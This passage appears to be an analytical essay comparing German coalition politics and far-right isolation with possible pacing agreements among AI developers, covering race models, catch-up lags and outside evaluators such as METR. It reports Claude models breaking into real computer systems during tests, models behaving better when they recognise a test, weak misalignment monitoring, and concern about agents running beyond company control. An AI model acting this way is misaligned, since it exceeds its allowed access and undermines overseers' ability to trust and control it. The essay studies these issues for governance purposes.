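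The outcome depends on the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's term for the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so it makes pacing easier to sustain as well as making the technology safer.

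The middle range is probably closest to the situation the developers describe in their own statements. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a slight lead earns 0.3448 if it keeps racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again. Even this 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going.

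In this model, the threat to race for ever sustains pacing whenever firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing, unless the danger is so great that nobody would believe the threat. This condition is easier to meet than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees a breach at once and responds, so a cheat never gets *T*. If firms can hide their progress for a while before releasing a model, cheating becomes tempting again, and a long enough delay makes pacing impossible to sustain at intermediate levels of risk.

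*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, which could both prefer a moratorium out of self-interest. Like Fudenberg and Koh's model, it has only two players, so it doesn't cover what happens when a third declines to take part.

### What cartels show about joining and leaving

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and set the price. Members have to limit their output to keep the price high. Firms outside the cartel can sell as much as they like at that price, so they always earn more than the members.

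A member may still choose to stay, because leaving weakens the cartel and lowers the price for every firm, including the one that left. d'Aspremont and colleagues called a cartel internally stable if no member gains by leaving and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. They proved that, for any finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel meets both conditions.

In their worked example the only stable cartel has three members, however many firms the industry has beyond that. For an industry of five, their demand and cost functions give these profits, in thousandths:

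| Cartel members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 125 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 |
| 2 | 130 | 136 |
| 3 | 137 | 151 |
| 4 | 149 | 177 |
| 5 | 167 | – |

With three members, the cartel is stable, because a member's profit would fall from 137 to 136 if it left, and an outsider's would fall from 151 to 149 if it joined. All five firms would earn more, 167 each, in a cartel of the whole industry, which game theorists call a grand coalition. But that cartel would not last, because any one firm could leave and earn 177.

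A safety pact has the same basic problem. A developer outside it benefits from the lower risk and can also win customers while the members hold back. Two differences make a safety pact more fragile than a price cartel. First, new developers can appear, whereas the cartel model fixes the number of firms. Second, an outsider to a price cartel only takes some sales and pushes the price down a little. In a pacing agreement, the danger depends on the most capable AI model in existence, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so one outsider at the frontier can undo everybody else's restraint.

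### Few members or many

Admitting every capable developer makes a pact harder to agree on, because the group is larger. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), violations are observable when there are few laboratories, but each deal still takes resources to set up and verify. If every pair of members needs its own arrangement, a group of three needs three arrangements and a group of six needs fifteen.

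The temptation to cheat can also grow with the number of members. Suppose members share a prize equally, and one who cheats can take all of it for one period, after which they race and nobody gets anything. For *k* members, the threshold from the repeated game is then 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.5 for two members, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six.

The trade-off appears when there are outsiders. In this example, some of six developers form a pact, and each of the others has the same chance per period of catching up and ending the pact. The table gives the lowest *d* at which the members keep the agreement. The numbers are again invented.

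| Members | Outsiders | Lowest *d* if each outsider's chance is 5% | Lowest *d* if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.61 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 0.78 | none |
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 0.84 | none |
| 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Two developers can keep an agreement more easily than six if outsiders are slow to catch up. If outsiders catch up quickly, a pact that leaves out any of the six won't hold, however patient its members are, and only an agreement among all six can work. Whether the leaders are better off excluding newcomers or including them therefore depends on how quickly the newcomers catch up.

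### Models of AI races

Models built for AI tend to support the case for including everyone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner causes a disaster depends only on how much safety it gave up.

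The model also includes a measure of enmity. At its maximum of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. With enmity at 1, equal weight on capability and safety, and no team knowing how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to zero and 60%.

In the model, a pact can be represented as a group of teams that act as one. With five teams and full enmity, a pact of three leaves three competitors, the pact and two outsiders, and lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 67%. A pact of four lowers it to 50%. It falls to zero only when the fifth team joins, so adding the last outsider reduces the risk more than adding the first three recruits did.

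Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger rises when teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, to 67% for two teams and 83% for five in the example above, because a leader that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners. This appears to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, but Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't punish anybody afterwards, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful to developers that already have an agreement than to those that don't.

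The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors asked what happens when developers can choose whether to make an agreement. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whoever does best. In their baseline model, *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones give up nothing and move faster, but may lose everything they have gained.

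When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome of a short race depends on the risk of losing everything. Above 78%, developers choose safety on their own. Below 33%, taking the risk is better even for the group as a whole. Between those values, the group would do better with safety, but individual developers copy the ones that take risks.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers that can promise each other, before the race begins, to act safely. The promise counts only if both make it. If one breaks it, its partner or an institution can slow it down as a penalty. Developers that never promised face no penalty. In simulated populations of 100, such commitments reduced unsafe behaviour in the middle zone and, unlike penalties for everyone, did not suppress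 it in the low-risk zone. When punishing a partner slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made promises intending to break them.

This is the most encouraging formal result for voluntary pacts, but two of its assumptions matter here. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A group of companies might accept a 30% chance of that, but the public would probably not accept the same chance of a disaster that harmed everyone. Society therefore wants safety across a much wider range than the model's middle zone.

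The other assumption is that committed developers act safely towards a partner who has made the same promise and unsafely towards one who hasn't, which stops non-signatories from exploiting them. That works when developers meet in pairs. But Anthropic can't train its next model slowly with respect to Google and quickly with respect to DeepSeek, so a single non-signatory could lead it to abandon restraint towards everyone. Han and colleagues also tested committed developers who always stay safe and found a similar overall level of safety. They left agreements among more than two parties to future work.

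### How long outsiders need to catch up

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the simplest version of the outsider argument in 2026 when he said, according to Axios, "We can't pause," because the Chinese wouldn't. Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders to an American pact, and they make the strongest open-weight models. Estimates of how far they are behind American developers differ, but by less than the public argument might suggest.

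The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with its October 2025 estimate of three months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, measured a larger gap, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

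Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap and which tests they use. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, but Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

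Newcomers don't catch up in everything at once. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But American and British government testers found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The cyber lag may matter more than a general score because cyber ability is one of the main reasons for pacing. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten. By October, the estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months.

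A reasonable estimate of the overall lag is four to eight months. The actual lag may be longer, because the comparisons mostly cover released models and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April.

Falling prices show how quickly a capability spreads once somebody has it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) and an estimate by Epoch AI both suggest that the cost of a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Other studies cited in *The Price of Progress* found rates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At a tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. These figures mainly cover the cost of running models, so they are weak evidence of how soon a newcomer could train one.

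Converting a lag into a value for *q* also requires knowing how much the leaders slow down. If outsiders keep their present speed, they close a four-month gap in four months when the leaders stop, and in eight months when the leaders continue at half speed. The table gives the time to catch up and, in brackets, the probability per quarter that would produce the same average wait.

| Present lag | Leaders stop | Leaders at half speed | Leaders at three-quarter speed |
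|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months (0.75) | 8 months (0.38) | 16 months (0.19) |
| 8 months | 8 months (0.38) | 16 months (0.19) | 32 months (0.09) |

With the payoffs used earlier and *d* = 0.6, restraint would hold only with the mildest slowdown and the longer lag. But a *d* of 0.6 per quarter means valuing profits a year away at 13% of their worth, which is extreme even for an impatient company. At *d* = 0.9, restraint holds up to *q* = 0.44, which covers every case in the table except a complete stop with a four-month lag. The outsiders' speed probably doesn't prevent the leaders from keeping a moderate agreement.

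An outsider limits how long the agreement can delay a dangerous capability. If the leaders would have reached that capability in January and the best outsider is seven months behind, the outsider will reach it in August whatever the leaders do. A pact that leaves the outsider out can therefore delay the capability by seven months at most, less than the one or two years Amodei hoped for.

The limit is looser if outsiders slow down when the leaders do. Many outsiders learn from the leaders' published work, and some train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation), so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. They also have less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's large data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's biggest, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter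 of 2026. But customers and researchers might move to developers that haven't slowed down. For the first year or so, outsiders' dependence on the leaders seems likely to matter more, but no one has observed and measured a slowdown.

### Why a coalition can live with outsiders

A governing coalition needs only a majority of seats, which it can't lose between elections just because a rival becomes more popular. The AfD is now well ahead of the CDU/CSU in the polls, but it still has only the seats it won in 2025. In the repeated game, *q* is close to zero for most of a parliamentary term and jumps on election day, as the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance showed in 2025 by narrowly failing to enter the Bundestag.

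All four completed grand coalitions lasted until the regular election, even though everyone knew roughly when it would come and a known deadline should make cooperation unravel from the end. The payoffs plausibly explain this. For a party with no other workable partner and poor prospects in an early election, the payoff for defecting (*T*) is hardly higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation (*R*), or even lower, so the party needs very little patience to keep cooperating.

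Unlike coalition parties, AI developers have no fixed term or majority to protect them. If nine of ten capable developers agreed to slow down and the tenth continued to the frontier, the nine would have given up time and revenue to delay frontier AI by a few months.

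## How the partners check on each other

In the repeated game, each partner notices at once when the other breaks the agreement. In practice, someone has to find out, because the Christian Democrats don't draft the SPD's pension bills and nobody at OpenAI can look up what Anthropic is training.

### How German parties watch each other's ministers

Coalition parties divide the ministries between them, and ministries draft most of the bills that become law. A ministry's officials know their subject better than the partner does, so a minister can write a bill that departs from the coalition's compromise and hope the partner overlooks it.

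German parties start by writing the bargain down. Kiesinger's coalition had no formal written agreement in 1966, but the agreements of 2013 and 2018 each ran to more than 170 pages. No court would enforce them, but they are useful because both sides can look up later what they promised. In 2018 the parties also agreed to vote together on every question in the Bundestag, including those the agreement left open, and to review their progress halfway through the term.

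Disputes go to the coalition committee, which can only settle those that somebody has already noticed. The committee descends from the Kressbronn circle, which the leaders of the first grand coalition formed in 1967.

A coalition party can check on its partner by placing a junior minister in a department the partner runs. In *Keeping Tabs on Partners* (2001), Michael Thies compared the party of each junior minister with that of the minister above them. He found that coalition parties placed junior ministers under their partners' ministers far more often than chance would explain in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, but not in Germany. German junior ministers, called parliamentary state secretaries or ministers of state, usually belong to their minister's party. Exceptions include Maria Böhmer of the CDU, who served in the SPD-led foreign ministry from 2013 to 2017.

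German coalition parties do much of their checking on each other in parliament. Dong-Hun Kim and Gerhard Loewenberg, in *The Role of Parliamentary Committees in Coalition Governments* (2005), found that coalition parties tend to chair the Bundestag committees that oversee their partners' ministries. Those committees often rewrite bills before the final vote. Peter Struck, who led the SPD group during the second grand coalition, liked to say that no bill leaves the Bundestag unchanged.

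Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg tested whether disagreement between coalition partners affects how parliament handles government bills. For *Policing the Bargain* (2004), they used expert surveys to estimate how far the minister's party stood from its partners on the subject of each bill in Germany and the Netherlands. Bills took longer to get through parliament when the partners were further apart. For *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review* (2005), they counted the articles that parliament changed in more than 300 bills from the same two countries. Disagreement within the coalition led to more changes, while disagreement with the opposition made little difference.

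Martin and Vanberg's *Parliaments and Coalitions* (2011) extended the count to about 1,300 bills in five countries. Divided coalitions amended their ministers' bills more heavily in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, which have strong parliamentary committees. The book found no such pattern in France and Ireland, where committees were weak. French and Irish parties presumably distrusted their partners just as much, but they lacked committees strong enough to examine and change bills.

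A count of changed articles is a crude measure, since a corrected date counts as much as a reversed policy. It also leaves out ministers who stick to the compromise because they know the partner will read the bill. So the studies may understate how well the partners police each other.

The coalitions keep most of their promises. Robert Vehrkamp and Theres Matthiess, working for the Bertelsmann Foundation, counted 188 checkable pledges in the 2013 agreement, of which the government fulfilled about four-fifths in full or in part. In *Besser als ihr Ruf* ("Better than its reputation", 2019), they found that after fifteen months the government had fulfilled or substantially begun about 61% of the 296 pledges in the 2018 agreement, although only about one voter in ten thought it was keeping most of its promises. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the second covers less than half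 a term and includes unfinished work. Monitoring may not be the reason for either rate, since parties may simply promise what they already intend to do.

The final sanction is to end the coalition. A party can withdraw its ministers, as the FDP did in 1966, or the chancellor can dismiss them. Milder penalties are available first. For example, the SPD's members can delay a Christian Democrat's bill in committee until the CDU/CSU acts on something the SPD wants.

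### What developers have instead

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul to publish are the nearest equivalent to a coalition agreement. Each sets out which risks the developer will test for and what it will do about them. The frameworks have enough in common that METR, the evaluation group that Amodei named in his plan, published a comparison of their shared components in December 2025. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it without the others' agreement.

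Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by the safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that the third version abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The prisoner's dilemma offers an argument for his position, since a company that stops alone mostly hands the lead to somebody else. But a German chancellor who wanted the same flexibility about a coalition agreement would have to ask the other party.

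In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test for made-up facts, and that they were worse than o3 at resisting some attempts to get round their safeguards.

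Each company reported faults in the other's models, and each also published findings favourable to its rival. However, the tests covered models that customers could already use, so they did not show OpenAI what Anthropic was training next, or how fast. Access also depended on goodwill. *Wired* reported that same August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

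Under the White House Accord, internal teams and outside auditors examine a company's controls but report to the company's own board rather than to the other signatories. METR has come closer to being a shared inspector. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents might start running without the company's control. All four companies took part voluntarily in the pilot, which covered four weeks.

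### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before OpenAI had a final version to test. Companies also use models internally long before release, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

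Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

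Nobody has settled who should pay for evaluations. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in, or depend on, the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years. Accenture will be evaluating the models of a commercial partner, since the two set up a joint business in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Anthropic also conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

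METR is a nonprofit that takes no cash from AI companies but does accept tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. These can be worth millions of dollars. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it isn't, partly because of these tokens. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. By its own account, some of METR's employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and it works from a building that hosts some of those staff. Part of METR's recent funding came through a programme financed by a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and SE Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and the bank can't dismiss them.

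SE Gyges is right about the comparison with banks, but that doesn't make METR's work worthless, because METR had already criticised Anthropic in print. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because other evidence about the model had since appeared, and Anthropic prepared a revised version in response.

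Preparing material for an outsider can also turn up things the company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test sessions and found three in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, staff assembling records for METR found a fourth break-in in a set the search had missed. The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic made the discovery itself, before METR had started work there, but it might have taken much longer without a request from outside.

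### What METR could confirm

In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models the company had in July. These reviews are the best evidence so far of what outside checking can achieve.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) dealt with the danger that a model might pursue its own aims and do catastrophic harm. Anthropic had built its case from eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

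METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Those limits become less reassuring as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

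The reviewers had agreed to the job before the October arrangement and did not have employee-like access. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but not whether the facts in it were true. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out parts of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

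METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, went much deeper. It drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report.

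METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic hadn't stated anything false, and it thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public report couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

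Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the October arrangement lets METR publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still black out confidential information, but METR can tell readers when this happens and whether the missing material mattered. The light review appeared uncut, but METR's thorough review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed in November that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

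In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low but criticised how the company reached it. That pattern might come from an evaluator too friendly to the company it reviews, or from an honest one examining models that were not yet very dangerous, and outsiders can tell which only by reading the evidence.

### What a breach would cost

If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise to slow down, it could publish that conclusion, and embarrassment does have some effect. Anthropic wrote to Congress playing down the break-ins as the result of a configuration error, and later backed away from the letter. According to Mowshowitz, when Calvin listed the letter among the company's failings, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better.

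METR can't fine Anthropic or delay a model. The accord has no legal force, and the largest fine under California's law is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. OpenAI's main response to a breach would be to start racing again. That threat may be enough to deter Anthropic, but carrying it out would bring back the danger the two companies agreed to avoid. When a German coalition collapses, the parties form another one, as they did in 1966, or the country holds an early election, as it did in 2025.

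Developers also lack the milder penalties that coalition partners can impose on each other. OpenAI can't delay Anthropic's next model until Anthropic corrects a breach. Developers could create a similar penalty by contract, such as a deposit that a company forfeits if the evaluators find a breach. None of the agreements signed so far includes such a deposit.

### Can anyone verify pace?

An agreement can hold even if the partners take time to notice a breach. If noticing takes *L* periods, the cheat gets the temptation payoff *T* for *L* periods instead of one. A partner then has no incentive to cheat if *d*ᴸ, where *d* is the discount factor, is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the payoffs used earlier, the right-hand side is 0.5. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter would keep its word even if its rival needed six quarters to notice a breach (0.9⁶ is 0.53), but not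 if it needed seven (0.48).

Six quarters is probably long enough to catch a large breach. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If two developers agreed to halve that pace and one did not slow down, it would be 1.75 points above its limit after one quarter and 3.5 after two. Tests accurate to within three points would show the breach after half a year. The developer could hide its progress from the public by not releasing its best model, but it could not hide it from evaluators working in its offices.

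The tests are the weaker part of this calculation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Testers need tasks the models can't yet do, and a task that would take a skilled person weeks is expensive to write and try out on people. Inside information doesn't remove the uncertainty either. METR found that much of the private evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. A rival can't enforce a precise limit on a company's acceleration if the company itself can't measure it precisely.

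Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the talk of verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Her argument also applies to pace, because an inspector cannot yet check what Amodei calls "limits on the rate of unchecked progress".

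Other promises would be easier to police. A developer could promise not to start a training run above a certain size, or not to let a new model work on its successor, until the evaluators had agreed. Somebody inside the company can see whether it has kept such a promise. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, after the summer's incidents. An embedded evaluator could confirm a claim like that without measuring the company's rate of progress. A limit on the size of training runs would need regular tightening, though, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

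Rivals would also have to trust the evaluator's findings without seeing all the evidence. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", the same companies that would want to check on it. Cotra reports that developers learn about each other's safety work mostly from publications, and that attempts to share evidence privately have proved very difficult. In the Bundestag, by contrast, the CDU/CSU can read every line of an SPD minister's bill. To get round this problem, the same evaluators could work inside all the leading companies and tell each only whether the others had kept their promises. METR would need many more people for that than the six it has at Anthropic.

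## What the isolation of the AfD has achieved

The partners to an agreement have to decide how to treat those outside it, however well they monitor each other. Germany's other parties have had to make that decision about the AfD since it was founded in 2013, and at federal level they have chosen to isolate it.

People often confuse the claim that grand coalitions strengthen fringe parties with the claim that a cordon sanitaire contains them. The first claim assumes that voters who are tired of both large blocs have to look further out for an opposition. A country can have a cordon without a grand coalition, as Germany did from 2021 to 2025, when Olaf Scholz governed without the CDU/CSU and no other party in the Bundestag would govern with the AfD.

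### The far-right vote after each government

The table covers the elections that followed the four completed grand coalitions, and two others.

| Election | Government before it | Party | Share of the vote | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | grand coalition | NPD | 4.3% | +2.3 |
| 2009 | grand coalition | NPD | 1.5% | −0.1 |
| 2013 | CDU/CSU and FDP | AfD | 4.7% | new |
| 2017 | grand coalition | AfD | 12.6% | +7.9 |
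| 2021 | grand coalition | AfD | 10.3% | −2.3 |
| 2025 | SPD, Greens and FDP | AfD | 20.8% | +10.5 |

The AfD's rise between 2013 and 2017 fits the claim that grand coalitions strengthen fringe parties. But its vote fell after the grand coalition of 2018, then doubled while the CDU/CSU led the opposition. In 2025, dissatisfied conservatives could vote for a large mainstream party, but many still chose the AfD.

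Migration seems to explain these results better than the type of coalition. More than a million people applied for asylum in Germany in 2015 and 2016. By the 2021 election the pandemic had drawn attention away from migration, and by 2025 asylum applications had climbed again and prices had risen sharply. The AfD has since grown under Merz, to 27% in the early December poll, so the current grand coalition may yet support the claim.

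The older evidence that grand coalitions help the far right is the NPD's 4.3% in the 1969 federal election. The party entered the state parliaments of Hesse and Bavaria in November 1966, during a recession and a few weeks before Kiesinger's grand coalition took office, so the coalition can't have started the party's rise. It may have prolonged that rise, since the NPD sat in seven state parliaments by 1968. In 1972, after three years with the CDU/CSU in opposition, the party won only 0.6%, but the economy had also recovered by then.

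The far right did not visibly benefit from Merkel's first grand coalition. In the 2009 election, the FDP, the Left and the Greens all had their best results up to that point. Voters who wanted to punish the government turned to these three established parties.

### Evidence from other countries

Six German elections are too few to settle the question. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Right-Wing Extremist Party Success*, Arzheimer and Carter (2006) pooled surveys of 50,276 people from 24 elections in seven West European countries between 1984 and 2001. They estimated how the odds of voting for the extreme right varied with a voter's sex, age, education and class, and with national conditions such as unemployment and whether a grand coalition had governed just before the election.

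A preceding grand coalition multiplied the odds of an extreme-right vote by 2.01. In one scenario, with unemployment at 6%, it raised the probability of such a vote from 12% to 22% for a male manual worker under 25 with little schooling, and from 2% to 4% for a university-educated woman aged 45 to 54.

That effect is large but very uncertain. The coefficient of 0.699 has a standard error of 0.356, which implies a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier from 1.0 (no effect) to 4.0. Germany had no federal grand coalition in those years, so the estimate is based on other countries, presumably mainly Austria. Arzheimer and Carter cautioned that they had only 24 elections and might have left out something important.

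Grand coalitions could also have a slower effect, by making the large parties more alike. Spoon and Klüver (2019), in *Party convergence and vote switching*, combined nearly 15,000 individual vote choices from 30 European elections between 2001 and 2013 with a measure of the distance between mainstream parties' manifestos. When those parties moved closer together, their voters became more likely to switch to a party outside the mainstream.

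However, most of the switchers did not go to the far right. *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?* (2019), Spoon and Klüver's summary of the work, reports that 36% went to communist parties, 26% to greens and 13% to nationalist parties. Arzheimer and Carter had also measured the distance between the main parties. They estimated that extreme-right voting rose slightly as the parties moved apart rather than closer together, though chance could explain the result.

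The two large parties may not suffer equally. Grant and Tilley (2023) argue in *Why the left has more to lose from ideological convergence than the right* that the centre-left loses more when it looks like its rival. That fits the 2009 election, when the SPD lost eleven points after governing with Merkel's CDU/CSU, which lost just over one.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all of this evidence. A large fringe party takes seats that a smaller coalition would need, as the AfD did in 2025. A country with a strong extreme right will therefore tend to have more grand coalitions, even if those coalitions do nothing to strengthen the extreme right.

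### What exclusion does to a party's vote

A cordon sanitaire keeps a party out of office as long as the other parties have a majority and can agree to use it. It is much less clear whether the cordon also reduces the party's vote.

Voting for a party that nobody will govern with is a poor way to change policy, so some voters may go elsewhere. But the vote still works well as a message to the other parties, and their refusal may make that message stronger. Van Spanje and Weber (2019), in *Does ostracism affect party support?*, used a model based on these two motives to predict that isolation lowers a party's support when the party would have had great influence in a coalition, and raises it when the party can send a strong signal from opposition. They tested this in a survey experiment with a representative Dutch sample and found both effects.

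The AfD meets both conditions. It would have great influence as the CDU/CSU's partner, and as the largest opposition party it sends the strongest signal. The model therefore doesn't predict whether the AfD gains or loses votes overall from being isolated. Van Spanje (2009) found in *Pariah Parties* that ostracised parties lose votes except in parliaments where the opposition has much influence. The Bundestag, with its strong committees, is probably such a parliament.

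Mainstream parties often refuse to work with the radical right but imitate it by adopting stricter immigration policies. Merz took this approach in opposition, having said in 2018 that he could halve the AfD's vote. Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022), in *Does accommodation work?*, tested whether such imitation reduces the radical right's vote, using 108 West European elections between 1976 and 2017. They compared how far each mainstream party's manifesto had moved towards the radical right on immigration with the change in the radical right's vote, and found an effect close to zero.

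They also followed individual voters through 70 elections in 13 countries. A party that moved towards the radical right won some voters back from it but tended to lose more, although the net loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The strategy did worse where the mainstream parties also kept a cordon sanitaire. Perhaps a party that adopts its rival's positions finds it harder to explain why the rival is unacceptable.

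*The Parroting the Pariah Effect* contradicts this, concluding from experiments and other data about individual voters that imitating a challenger while isolating it reduces its support. For the AfD, Krause and colleagues are probably the better guide. They studied only radical-right parties, and found that imitation helped such a party most clearly once it had won at least 5% in three consecutive national elections, a threshold the AfD reached in 2025.

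It may not matter very much whether other parties isolate the AfD or imitate it. Cohen told the University of Mannheim that the success of radical-right parties had so far been "relatively immune against the strategies of established parties".

### Moderation, and the Austrian alternative

People who want to bring radical parties into government hope that responsibility will moderate them. A comparison of ten West European anti-immigration parties gives this hope some support. Those that other parties treated normally became more moderate, while those they shunned stayed extreme. In expert surveys, the shunned parties stood about one point further right on a roughly ten-point scale.

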